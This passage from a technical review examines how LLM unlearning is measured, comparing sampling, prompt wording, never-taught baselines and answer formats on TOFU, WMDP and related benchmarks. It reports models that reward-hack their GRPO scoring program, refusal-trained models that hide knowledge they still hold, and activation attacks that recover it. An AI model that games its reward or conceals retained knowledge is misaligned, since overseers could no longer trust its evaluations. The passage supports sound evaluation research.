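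Scholten and colleagues' results on TOFU are harder to interpret. They sampled 1,024 replies to a single question and found that models with the same greedy ROUGE score could have very different spreads of sampled scores. For two gradient-ascent methods, the average over samples matched the greedy score, but individual replies varied considerably. They treat this variation as a sign of substantial leakage, and their summary score adds two standard deviations to the mean. But a model that gives a different wrong job for Ellison's father each time would also get varying ROUGE scores, because some wrong answers share more words with the reference than others. Before treating the variation as leakage, one would need to check whether any of the replies is right.

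Reisizadeh and colleagues make that check and ask how leakage grows with repeated attempts. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing reply among $k$ samples. They generate $n = 200$ replies to each question. When each reply simply counts as right or wrong, and $c$ of them are right, the estimate for one question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the probability that $k$ replies picked at random from the 200 include at least one right answer. It uses all 200 replies, so it varies less than an estimate from a single batch of $k$.

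The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU, judged by entailment and averaged over the questions. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE, a method proposed in the same paper, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds the leaking replies to the forget set.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Never taught | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
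| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

NPO's score rises from 0.206 with one sample to 0.745 with 128, but the never-taught model's score also rises, from 0.169 to 0.622, because many of the answers are guessable given enough attempts. The difference between the two scores is therefore the better measure of leakage. It grows from 0.037 to 0.123, or from 31% to 47% of the difference between the original and never-taught models. So repeated sampling revealed knowledge that a single reply would have understated, though much less than one would infer from the raw 0.745.

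RULE's score of 0.041 has the opposite problem. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe it as showing almost no leakage, but a model that had never learned about these authors would score 0.622, because it would sometimes guess correctly. RULE's much lower score suggests that the model has learned to avoid the right answers, or to avoid answering.

One of their examples from MUSE-News shows how a lucky guess can look like leaked knowledge. The question asks for the number of the Polish bus route that replaced route 666 to Hel. The answer is 669, which isn't hard to guess given the "666" in the question. The NPO model's greedy reply was nonsense, but the worst of its 64 samples contained the number, and so did the worst of 64 samples from the never-taught model.

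Reporting only the number of samples leaves out much of what determines the result, because the sampling settings also matter. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its choices among tokens, while top-p limits sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold $p$. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that top-p had the larger effect. With a top-p of 0.2, leakage barely rose with more samples, even at a temperature of 1.0. If "baker" alone has a probability of 0.40, a top-p of 0.2 excludes "lighthouse", however many samples the evaluator draws.

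Sampling is also less useful for recognition tests. Reisizadeh and colleagues report leak@k for WMDP's multiple-choice questions, and an RMU model's score rises with $k$. But a model choosing at random among four letters would have about a 90% chance of picking the right one at least once in eight attempts.

Scholten and colleagues suggest training the unlearned model to give less varied replies to forget-set questions. This makes a rare right answer less likely to appear, but doesn't require removing the knowledge behind it. It also didn't help in Reisizadeh and colleagues' TOFU test, where NPO with this extra training scored 0.764 at 128 samples, slightly above plain NPO.

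### How the wording of the request changes the result

An evaluator can also draw out a hidden answer by asking differently. Yu and colleagues tested this on 400 TOFU questions with five types of prompt:

- The original type uses the benchmark question unchanged.
- A paraphrase asks for the same fact in other words.
- An indirect prompt asks about the author in general, for instance "Tell me about Hsiao Yun-Hwa."
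- A clue prompt gives part of the original question with a blank, or asks for "the missing piece of information".
- An extraction prompt asks the model to recover the fact, make its best guess, or reproduce the exact answer because the user is "testing memorization".

They used one prompt per question for each of the first two types and three for each of the others, making 4,400 replies per model. They then measured how often the replies contained the exact answer or a known alias, and calculated each reply's ROUGE-L recall.

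| Model | Exact answer, average of five types | Exact answer, extraction | ROUGE-L, average of five types | ROUGE-L, extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.27% | 17.75% | 0.445 | 0.589 |
| Never taught | 0.32% | 0.50% | 0.304 | 0.360 |
| SimNPO | 5.38% | 9.42% | 0.414 | 0.530 |
| NPO | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.268 | 0.311 |
| RMU | 0.62% | 1.50% | 0.288 | 0.330 |
| Cascade | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.043 | 0.070 |

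SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and Cascade is Yu and colleagues' proposed method. For the original model, extraction prompts produced the exact answer 17.75% of the time, while the other four prompt types averaged about 7%. RMU and SimNPO show the same pattern at lower rates. In one case, the RMU model answered a direct question about an author's name by saying that details were unavailable, but gave the name, Tae-ho Park, in response to an extraction prompt. More forceful wording doesn't always help, though. The original model correctly named another author as Rajeev Majumdar of Dhaka when asked directly, but gave Agatha Christie of Toronto when asked to reproduce the exact answer.

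Two of the prompt types are poor tests of the target fact. The clue prompts with a blank remove the last quarter of the question, so the blank doesn't stand for the answer. One begins as a request for the name of an author with a given birthplace and birth date, then ends at "who ___." The natural completion describes what the author writes without naming her. Indirect prompts contain the author's name, so when the name is the answer, the model only has to repeat it. Averages over all five types therefore mix real attempts to recover the knowledge with prompts that elicit something else or contain the answer.

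The exact-match measure is also very strict. Even the original model, which had trained on these answers, passed only 9.27% of the time, so NPO's 0.00% is weaker evidence of unlearning than it looks. ROUGE is less strict, but the never-taught model scores 0.304, above both NPO and RMU. It can match much of a reference sentence just by answering in the expected form.

Cascade's much lower ROUGE score is probably due largely to refusals. In the examples Yu and colleagues print, it often outputs something like "I'm not sure I can help with that", which shares few words with any reference answer. To check how misleading this could be, they trained another model simply to refuse forget-set questions. That model's ROUGE score on the standard questions was only 0.034, but it still assigned the reference answers an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.95 for the original model. Cascade's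 average probability was 0.16, close to the never-taught model's 0.12. The ROUGE score alone would not have distinguished Cascade from a model that had merely learned to refuse.

### What a lower benchmark score can hide

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, show how differently models with similar benchmark scores can reply. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to make models unlearn facts about celebrities from RWKU. In GRPO, the model writes a group of replies to each prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring replies more likely.

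They compared four rewards on Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The first rewarded leaving out words on a list associated with the person, and the second added a penalty for refusing. The third used a language model to reward useful answers about the broader topic that didn't reveal the target facts. The fourth rewarded refusals. In the runs below, the models first trained on examples of broad answers, because GRPO can only reinforce replies that a model already sometimes produces.

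All four rewards lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's RWKU forget score. The median drop was 0.316 for the word list, 0.217 for the version with a penalty for refusing, and 0.261 for rewarding refusals. Balbastre and colleagues then used a separate judge model to label replies to prompts they had kept out of training. The table gives the median share of replies with each label across ten celebrities.

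| Reward | Useful broad answer | Leaks the facts in meaning | Refuses or avoids the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out listed words | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| The same, with a penalty for refusing | 95% | 45% | 33% |
| Broad answers without the facts | 98% | 2% | 83% |
| Refusing | 7% | 0% | 100% |

The word-list reward produced the largest of the three drops given above, but the resulting model still leaked in about a third of its audited replies. A model can avoid every listed word and still reveal the fact by paraphrasing it. The reward for refusing produced a smaller drop and no leakage in the median case, but the model gave almost no useful answers. The RWKU score did not show these differences in leakage and usefulness.

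A reply can have more than one label. The label behind the 83% for models rewarded for broad answers includes avoiding the specific topic, which that reward encouraged, so the figure isn't simply a refusal rate. Almost all of these models' replies also counted as useful broad answers.

Some models also learned to satisfy the scoring program without doing what the researchers wanted. In runs without the preliminary training, models penalized for refusing sometimes produced general statements about AI policy, which the separate judge counted as refusals but the program did not. Some 7-billion-parameter models trained to refuse instead wrote short fragments related to the celebrity, which the program wrongly counted as refusals. Using the same program for training and testing would have hidden both problems.

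Balbastre and colleagues generated every reply in their audits at temperature zero, which is greedy decoding. The audits would therefore have missed a celebrity's details if they appeared in only one sampled reply out of fifty.

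## What does a model that never learned the material score in each format?

An unlearned model that answers 35% of four-option questions correctly is ten points above chance. Those ten points count as leftover knowledge only if a model that never saw the material would score 25% on the same questions, and on widely used benchmarks it would usually score higher. One reason is that the options can give away the answer. The options for the question about Mara Ellison's father were "baker", "lighthouse keeper", "pilot" and "tax inspector", so anyone who always picks the longest option gets it right without having heard of her.

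### Answering without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On items it had not trained on, the model scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. It scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, so chance is 50%.

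These figures show how well a model could score from the wording of the options alone. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that can see the question may answer it without using such clues. But a model that lacks the knowledge has little else to base its answer on.

WMDP-Bio has the same weakness. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Corrected for guessing, that score would count as knowing 28% of the answers. When they gave three large models the options without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly end in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so the model probably had not memorised the answers.

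All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly. If their correct answers had been unrelated, they would have shared about 180, so they must have been responding to many of the same clues. Using some of those clues requires knowledge of biology. For example, one of the 405 questions asks what a particular enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. The correct option is a true statement about the enzyme, and someone who knows basic virology could recognise it and work out what the question was. A model that guesses well from the options alone may therefore be using knowledge of the subject.

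### Models trained without the material

The best way to find out what a model that never learned the material would score is to train one. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. To build a blocklist, they had a language model extract technical terms from the 24,453 biology papers in the forget set that Li and colleagues had released with WMDP. After a second check, the list contained 6,178 terms.

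Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a final phase of 50 billion tokens, which had a higher share of scientific text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main phase, but in the final phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only 5.0% of the total. The filtered models saw some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

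The filtered models only approximate a model that never learned the material. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents about the target topics, so a few such documents probably stayed in the training data. The filters also removed a lot of harmless text. For example, the weak filter removed an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic had cut short. Missed documents would raise a filtered model's score on WMDP-Bio, and losing ordinary biology text would lower it.

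O'Brien and colleagues made two subsets of the benchmark's 1,273 questions. For multiple choice, they dropped the 405 questions that all three large models had guessed, leaving 868. For answer-text scoring, where the prompt doesn't list the options, they dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the list, leaving 1,076.

The 868 questions are harder to guess than the full set, but they still contain clues, because a question was removed only if all three models answered it correctly. Llama 3.3 answered about 696 of all the questions correctly from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 removed questions leaves 291 correct answers out of 868, or 33.5%. A model that never learned the material could therefore score well above 25% on this subset.

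The filtered models did score above 25% in multiple choice:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the full set, a model that has seen very little of the target material scores about 40%. Zephyr-7B is a stronger model than the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained, so a version of it that had never seen the material would probably score at least 40%. Li and colleagues reported that Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on these questions after RMU. If the 40% estimate holds for Zephyr, removing knowledge can't fully explain a score that low, and RMU must also have interfered with how the model handles these questions. Measured against a floor of 25%, the same score would look like nearly complete forgetting.

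Filtering also lowered accuracy on the guessable questions by 17 to 24 points, about twice the drop on the other 868. If the unfiltered model had answered the guessable questions using only superficial clues such as length, filtering out biology should have made little difference. The unfiltered model probably recognised many of the correct options because it knew they were true. Dropping the guessable questions therefore also removes some good tests of knowledge.

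### Where the two formats disagree

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which pushes a model's activations on the target topic away from their original direction. They also tried a version that adds latent adversarial training, which trains the model to resist disturbances to its activations that would bring out the unwanted knowledge. The scores are on EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page, which accompanies the released models. The multiple-choice scores there differ by less than a point from those in the table above.

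| Model | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Answer-text scoring (1,076 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Strong filter, then circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% |

Circuit breaking appears to remove more knowledge than filtering in multiple choice, but less in answer-text scoring, where both filtered models are at chance. O'Brien and colleagues describe the differences as slight. Each score has a standard error of about one and a half points. The strong filter and plain circuit breaking differ by around two and a half standard errors in both formats, so that difference is probably real, but the weak filter's advantage in answer-text scoring could easily be noise. The reversal also disappears when adversarial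 training is added to circuit breaking, because the resulting model ties with the strong filter in answer-text scoring. Each row comes from a single trained model, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

Comparing with a never-taught model is more informative than the ranking. In multiple choice, plain circuit breaking scores 29.5%, about five points below the filtered models, which never learned the material. In answer-text scoring it is two to five points above them, which is 24% to 39% of the difference that exposure to the material makes. Someone who used only multiple choice would therefore conclude that all the knowledge was gone, although answer-text scoring suggests that a good part of it was left.

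The last row of the table helps to explain the low multiple-choice score. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the strongly filtered model, its multiple-choice accuracy fell about ten points, from 35.4% to 25.0%, even though it had very little of the target knowledge to lose. The unfiltered model's accuracy fell by thirteen and a half points. The filtered model's answer-text score barely changed. Most of circuit breaking's effect on multiple-choice scores may therefore be unrelated to removing the target knowledge. It could be preventing the model from using clues in the options or from applying general biology.

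A separate experiment supports this reading. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well because the abstract contained the answer. The circuit-broken models tended not to answer correctly even though they had the same abstracts. Circuit breaking had made it harder for them to process text about the topic, regardless of what they knew about it beforehand.

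Further training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biological threats, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. If WikiText had contained the answers, the filtered models would have learned them too, so the circuit-broken models must have kept much of the knowledge.

Models normally score differently in the two formats even without unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested several open models on the same two subsets. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6% in multiple choice and 46.3% in answer-text scoring, while Tulu-3 8B scored 61.4% and 49.8%. Gemma-3 4B scored 36.2% in answer-text scoring, almost the same as the unfiltered model, but was nine points ahead of it in multiple choice. So when an unlearned model scores higher in multiple choice than in answer-text scoring, the whole gap may have existed before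 unlearning.

### Knowledge or test-taking

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked their models by adding disturbances to the activations at five layers. They optimised the disturbances to make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then tested the disturbed model on other questions. Against the filtered models, the attack worked surprisingly well in multiple choice but failed in answer-text scoring. The researchers speculate that the disturbed models had learned general heuristics for answering multiple-choice questions.

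This is plausible, because 32 questions can't contain much of the missing biology but could easily teach a preference for long or detailed options. Chandak and colleagues show that a model can learn a lot from options alone. When they gave Qwen3-4B the MMLU-Pro options without the questions, it scored 23% before fine-tuning on that task and 41% after. The fine-tuning used many more than 32 examples, however.

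A failed experiment in *Deep Ignorance* suggests the same thing. O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by also training models on false biology. They had a language model rewrite the papers in the forget set with wrong numbers, names and mechanisms. Training on these documents often raised scores on the biology tests, and the researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the answer options. But for one of the two versions of the documents, they instructed the language model to keep common-knowledge biology intact, so that version may also have taught the models some true biology.

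In another experiment, they trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, after applying the blocklist. Accuracy on the 868 questions rose by about two points in both, from 43.6% to 45.6% in the unfiltered model and from 33.9% to 35.8% in the filtered one. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore doesn't explain why the filtered model does worse. Training on general multiple-choice questions also helped little, so if the attack did teach heuristics, they were probably specific to how WMDP's options are written.

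The simplest test of the conjecture is to remove the questions and give the disturbed model only the options. If it has learned to exploit their wording, its accuracy should rise there too. A second test is to rewrite the wrong options to match the correct one in length and detail. If the conjecture is right, this should eliminate most of the gain. A third is to optimise the disturbance on questions about law or history. If that raised biology scores by as much, the attack could hardly be recovering biology. No single test is conclusive, since a model that had recovered some biology would also do better when given only the options. But the conjecture would be hard to maintain if it failed all three.

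### What ignorance looks like in free text

Answer-text scoring is still a recognition test, so it doesn't show what a model that never learned the material would write. The *Deep Ignorance* models are also poorly suited to a test of free writing, because they weren't trained to respond to users. EleutherAI warns that they often repeat themselves and don't follow instructions.

Answer-text scoring can be a poor substitute for checking written answers. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on difficult mathematics problems and measured how well each scoring method agreed with a rule-based check of the model's written answers. They used Scott's π, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Agreement was 0.26 for multiple choice, 0.07 for answer-text scoring, and 0.97 when a second model compared the written answers with a reference. Mathematics exaggerates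 the problem because the model needs to write out its working, which answer-text scoring doesn't allow. The problem should be smaller for questions about a single fact, but we don't have equivalent figures for WMDP-Bio.

For generation, the best baselines come from benchmarks that include a model retrained without the forget set. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) proposed an unlearning method and compared its results with those of retrained models on several benchmarks, including Hubble, which uses 8-billion-parameter models that its developers trained from scratch. In the table, the scores for continuations measure word overlap with the true text, and the score for questions is the average probability the model gives to the right answer.

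| Generation test | Original model | Never-taught model |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE-News, continuations | 0.584 | 0.208 |
| MUSE-Books, questions | 0.594 | 0.289 |
| Hubble facts about people and places, continuations | 1.000 | 0.119 |
| Hubble literary texts, continuations | 0.197 | 0.169 |

Models that were never taught the material still score above zero. On MUSE-Books, RMU brought the score down to 0.002, far below the 0.289 of a model that had never read the books. It also reduced the score on material the model was supposed to keep from 0.669 to 0.000, so the model had broken down. The literary texts in Hubble are almost useless for measuring unlearning, because the original model scores only 0.028 higher than the one that was never taught them, and a method could look successful without having done anything.

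A never-taught model also behaves differently from one that refuses. Hu and colleagues print several models' answers to a TOFU question about the birth date of Rajeev Majumdar, an invented author born on June 9, 1951. The never-taught model confidently answers August 12, 1971. A model trained with DPO refuses to answer, which we wouldn't expect from a model with no special training about Majumdar. The NPO model answers April 17, 1951, and the SHRED model March 25, 1951. Hu and colleagues count both answers as successful forgetting because the dates are wrong, but both give the right year. This could be a coincidence in a single question, but grading the year separately for all the invented authors could show whether it is.

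Attacks that try to recover unlearned knowledge should also be compared with a model that was never taught it. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on 40 of the 400 questions in TOFU's forget set, then measured the average probability of the right answers. It rose by 0.67 for RMU, 0.47 for NPO and 0.15 for SHRED. The same training raised it by 0.05 for the never-taught model, which is what the 40 examples can teach by themselves. The rest of each rise, only 0.10 for SHRED, is better evidence that the model still had the knowledge.

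### Deciding what the model should never have seen

Training a model that never learned the material requires deciding what to leave out of its training data. WMDP comes with a forget corpus for biology and another for cybersecurity, and Hu and colleagues checked whether these contain the answers to the benchmark's questions. For each question, they searched the corpus for any word of at least seven characters from the correct answer, excluding common words. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

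Many of the matches were accidental. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches and judged that only one reflected shared knowledge. In one of the others, the correct answer mentions a special character in a password, and the search had matched "special" to "specially" in a document about memory on Android devices. Hu and colleagues estimate that a model could learn the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions from the corpus.

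Five matches are far too few for such a precise estimate, since one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The search could also miss real overlap when the important words are short or the corpus uses different ones. Hu and colleagues also needed to explain why SHRED lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only three to five points. Still, some of the questions clearly test more than a document could teach. To answer one of them, a model has to work out the output of a short program.

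If the estimate is roughly right, a model trained without the cybersecurity corpus would still score well above chance on the questions, and RMU affected much more than the contents of the corpus. Suppose the corpus taught 15% of the answers and the original model got all of those right. Reducing its accuracy on them to chance would lower the total by about 11 points, but RMU lowered Zephyr's by 16. Hu and colleagues think that RMU disrupts reasoning about the whole subject. That may suit a developer who wants a model that doesn't help hackers, but it is a poor result for someone who wanted to remove the contents of particular documents.

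The problem is smaller in biology. The biology forget set includes papers that the question writers used. O'Brien and colleagues also searched all of their training data for the set's technical terms, so their filtering removed other documents on the same topics.

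## Can a model that no longer states a fact still pick it from a list?

A model that no longer states a fact can often still pick it from a list, especially after refusal training. In the most direct comparison, Ye and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct unlearn facts about 200 public figures, then asked the models about the same people in four formats.

### The same people in four formats

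The four formats were direct questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice, and spelling out the answer one character at a time. Ye and colleagues measured the average probability the model assigned to the right answer, which in multiple choice means the right letter.

They compared four standard methods. Refusal training and DPO used direct questions about each person, paired with refusals, while gradient ascent and NPO used running text about the person. The table shows how much each method reduced the probability of the right answer. Its last column recalculates the multiple-choice reduction as a share of the probability above chance, assuming four options.

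| Model and method | Direct question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 9% |
| Llama, DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 7% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 31% |
| Llama, NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 30% |
| Mistral, refusal training | 33% | 24% | 11% | 18% |
| Mistral, DPO | 36% | 38% | 11% | 17% |
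| Mistral, gradient ascent | 42% | 41% | 3% | 5% |
| Mistral, NPO | 53% | 55% | 4% | 6% |

The cuts are percentages of the original model's value. For example, refusal training lowered Llama's average probability for the right letter from 71.5% to 67.4%, a cut of 6%, or about four percentage points. On direct questions, it lowered the probability from 46.1% to 19.3%.

Relative cuts in the right answer's probability make multiple choice look more resistant to unlearning than it is, because guessing alone gives the right letter an average probability of about 25%. A drop from 80% to 25% would remove everything above chance, but the relative cut would be only 69%. A 5% relative cut, from 80% to 76%, would leave about 93% of the above-chance part.

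Correcting for this barely changes the result for refusal training on Llama, which removed 58% of the probability on direct questions but only 9% of the above-chance part in multiple choice. The correction matters more for gradient ascent on Llama, where the reduction in multiple choice rises from 20% to 31%, compared with 49% on direct questions. On Mistral, gradient ascent and NPO still show a very large gap between the two formats.

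The other formats have floors too, because a model can sometimes guess that a famous person is an author or an actor. Ye and colleagues did not measure them. If those floors are well above zero, the real losses on direct questions and blanks were larger than the table suggests, and so was the gap. Multiple-choice scores can also fall below 25%, because a model that starts its reply with "I don't know" gives little probability to any letter. But after refusal training, Llama still gave the right letter an average probability of 67%, so it can't have been refusing most of these questions.

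### Refusals tied to the form of the question

Ye and colleagues propose two causes, one for each pair of methods. The first is that a model trained with refusal training or DPO can learn to refuse direct questions without learning how to treat the same fact elsewhere. If so, the effect should weaken as the test looks less like the training examples. On Llama, the effect was strongest on direct questions, weaker on fill-in-the-blank questions and weakest on multiple choice. The order was less regular on Mistral, where DPO hurt performance slightly more on fill-in-the-blank questions than on direct ones.

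Questions about people the model was supposed to remember provide better evidence. Refusal training cut Llama's probability of correctly answering direct questions about them by 48%, compared with 58% for the people it was supposed to forget. In multiple choice, the part of this probability above chance fell by about 9% for both groups. The training had mostly taught the model to refuse direct questions about anyone, and it had no visible effect in multiple choice that was specific to the people it was supposed to forget.

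Scores on general benchmarks fit this account. Refusal training and DPO had little effect on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which Ye and colleagues ran as multiple-choice tests, but considerably lowered scores on TriviaQA, which requires free-form answers. The models also refused some questions unrelated to the people they had unlearned.

The same thing happens with technical knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* trained a model to refuse questions about the WMDP biology material. The model refused many open questions but still had high accuracy on the same questions when it was given options. When the model was treated with RMU before the refusal training, its multiple-choice accuracy was low as well. An evaluator who saw only the refusals could not have told which of the two models had kept the knowledge.

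### Suppressed words and untouched labels

Gradient ascent and NPO don't train on questions, so the first cause can't explain their results. Ye and colleagues suggest that these methods suppress the words of the answer. Training on text about Stephen King lowers the probability of "1947" in that context, whether the prompt is a question or a sentence with a blank. That would explain why scores on the two formats fell by similar amounts. In multiple choice, the model has to output a label such as "A", and the training never lowered the probability of that label. The model may still identify 1947 as correct and give the letter beside it.

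Ye and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice items differ in two ways, which the researchers treat as a single difference in format. Multiple choice changes the tokens the model must output and puts the right answer in the prompt. A model with a weakened memory of King's birth year might recognise 1947 without being able to produce it, even if labels played no special role.

The spelling task separates these explanations better because the prompt doesn't contain the answer, and the model spells it character by character, using different tokens from those in the training text. On Llama, gradient ascent cut the probability of the right answer by 42% on direct questions but by only 15% when the model had to spell it, as the token explanation predicts.

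On Mistral, gradient ascent cut spelled answers by 55% and NPO cut them by 80%, both larger drops than on direct questions. But spelled answers about people the model was meant to remember also fell, by 42% and 72%, so the methods had probably damaged Mistral's ability to spell out answers at all. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this. The token explanation therefore has clear support from only one model.

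A simple additional test would be to show the model the options and ask it to copy out the right one instead of naming its letter. If suppressed words are the cause, the model should miss many questions it answered correctly by letter. If recognition is just easier, the change should make little difference.

Ye and colleagues also designed a method meant to work in every format. Rank-one concept redirection (ROCR) changes one layer's weights so that the model treats one person as another. After they redirected Stephen King to Donald Trump, the model gave *The Art of the Deal* as King's first published novel. Because the redirection replaces King himself, the model should do badly on questions about him in any format.

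ROCR lowered multiple-choice scores more than the other four methods did, removing 38% of the above-chance part on Llama and 29% on Mistral. But it lowered direct-answer scores much more, by 71% and 59%. Some of the remaining above-chance multiple-choice score could come from guessing based on the wording of the options, which a model never taught the facts could also do. There is no such model to compare against, so the share due to guessing is unknown.

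### Models that have learned false answers

A model can also stop stating a fact because it has learned to state something else. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) use "obfuscation" for methods that add false or irrelevant information to hide what a model knows. They argue that these methods leave the original connection in place, so a well-chosen question may still elicit the fact.

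Their definition of unlearning uses entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. For a person $X$, a relation $R$ such as "born in", and possible answers $Y$, they require

$$H_\theta(Y \mid X,R;\mathcal{D}) \approx H_\theta(Y \mid X,R;\mathcal{D}\setminus F)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $F$ is the fact to forget. The unlearned model should be about as uncertain as a model trained without the fact. Sun and colleagues expect an obfuscated model to be less uncertain, because it has moved probability from the true answer to a few false ones. They also treat a refusal as a sign of genuine unlearning, reasoning that a well-behaved model refuses when it lacks the answer. But a model that was never taught a fact doesn't always refuse, and the never-taught TOFU model gave a wrong birth date instead.

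Sun and colleagues' main example of obfuscation is a method called WHP+. A teacher model writes passages about other people, and the developers replace those people's names with the target's name and train a second model on the result. Sun and colleagues used the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to unlearn five pairs of people with Wikipedia articles, one pair at a time.

On open questions, the average ROUGE-L recall for these people fell from 53% to 21%. The model refused to answer only 9% of the questions and usually gave a false answer, such as that the Renaissance writer Benedetto Varchi was born in New York City. Some of the remaining 21% comes from wrong answers that repeat words from the question.

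Sun and colleagues then asked yes/no questions such as "Was Wilhelm Wattenbach born in Rantzau?" (he was). They also asked about false answers, some of which had appeared in the obfuscation training. The table shows the share of questions to which each model answered "yes", calculated from the accuracies they reported. DF-MCQ is their own method.

| Model | True answer | False answer used in obfuscation | Other false answer |
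|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 30% | 48% |
| WHP+ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DF-MCQ | 78% | 58% | 66% |

After WHP+, the model said "yes" to every false answer as well as to the true ones. Its replies therefore contain no information about which answer is true, and the first column alone cannot show whether WHP+ removed anything. Sun and colleagues describe this as a shortcut in which the target's name alone triggers a "yes". The tendency grew stronger with more obfuscation passages and higher learning rates, and it had a correlation of 0.84 with how well the model hid the truth on open questions. A more sensitive test would compare the probability of "yes" for the true and false answers to each question.

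Multiple-choice questions gave better evidence that some knowledge remained. Each question had five options: the right answer, one false answer from the obfuscation training and three other false answers. The original model scored 74.3% and the WHP+ model scored 36.7%. Chance is 20%, so the WHP+ model kept about 31% of the original model's above-chance accuracy.

The average hides a strange result for one pair of people, on which the WHP+ model scored 71.8%, well above the original model's 48.7%. Retained knowledge can't explain this increase, but the obfuscation training may have made some of the false options less attractive. For the other four pairs, average accuracy fell from 80.7% to 28.0%, so only about 13% of the original margin above chance remained. Two of those pairs were roughly at chance.

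A name can also suggest a nationality, so even a model that was never taught about these people might score somewhat above 20%. Sun and colleagues' experiment shows that a multiple-choice test can find traces of a fact that open questions miss, but the traces were small for most of these people. The probes also covered only one obfuscation method. Sun and colleagues tried NPO, which they count as an early form of obfuscation, but didn't probe it because it had badly damaged answers about other people.

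### Unlearning through multiple choice

Sun and colleagues' own method, DF-MCQ, reverses the usual arrangement by training on recognition questions. A language model writes 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person. Training then pushes the unlearned model to give every option the same probability, which means that nobody has to know the right answers. The method minimises

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P_\theta(c\mid X_i)\,\|\,U(c)\big] + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P_\theta(c\mid X_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{orig}}(c\mid X_j)\big]$$

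The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In the first sum, $X_i$ is a question about the target, $c$ is an option's letter and $U$ is the flat distribution. In the second, $X_j$ is a question about someone else, and the model should keep its original preferences among the answers.

The resulting model scored 18.9% on the five-option test. Its average entropy was 1.61, the highest possible value for five options, in each of the five pairs. This result isn't independent evidence of removal, because the method trains the model to spread its probability evenly on this kind of question. The model could have learned to do so whenever the target's name appears.

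Sun and colleagues argue that removing the knowledge is the easiest way for the model to meet the training objective, because in this format the model puts almost all of its probability on the option letters. That seems doubtful, because the retain questions are about other people, so the model can identify which questions call for a flat distribution from the target's name alone.

The training also seems to have affected multiple choice in particular. Sun and colleagues tested the model on information from the targets' Wikipedia articles that it was supposed to keep, such as where Rantzau is. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.2%, while the score on open questions hardly changed (59.6% to 60.5%).

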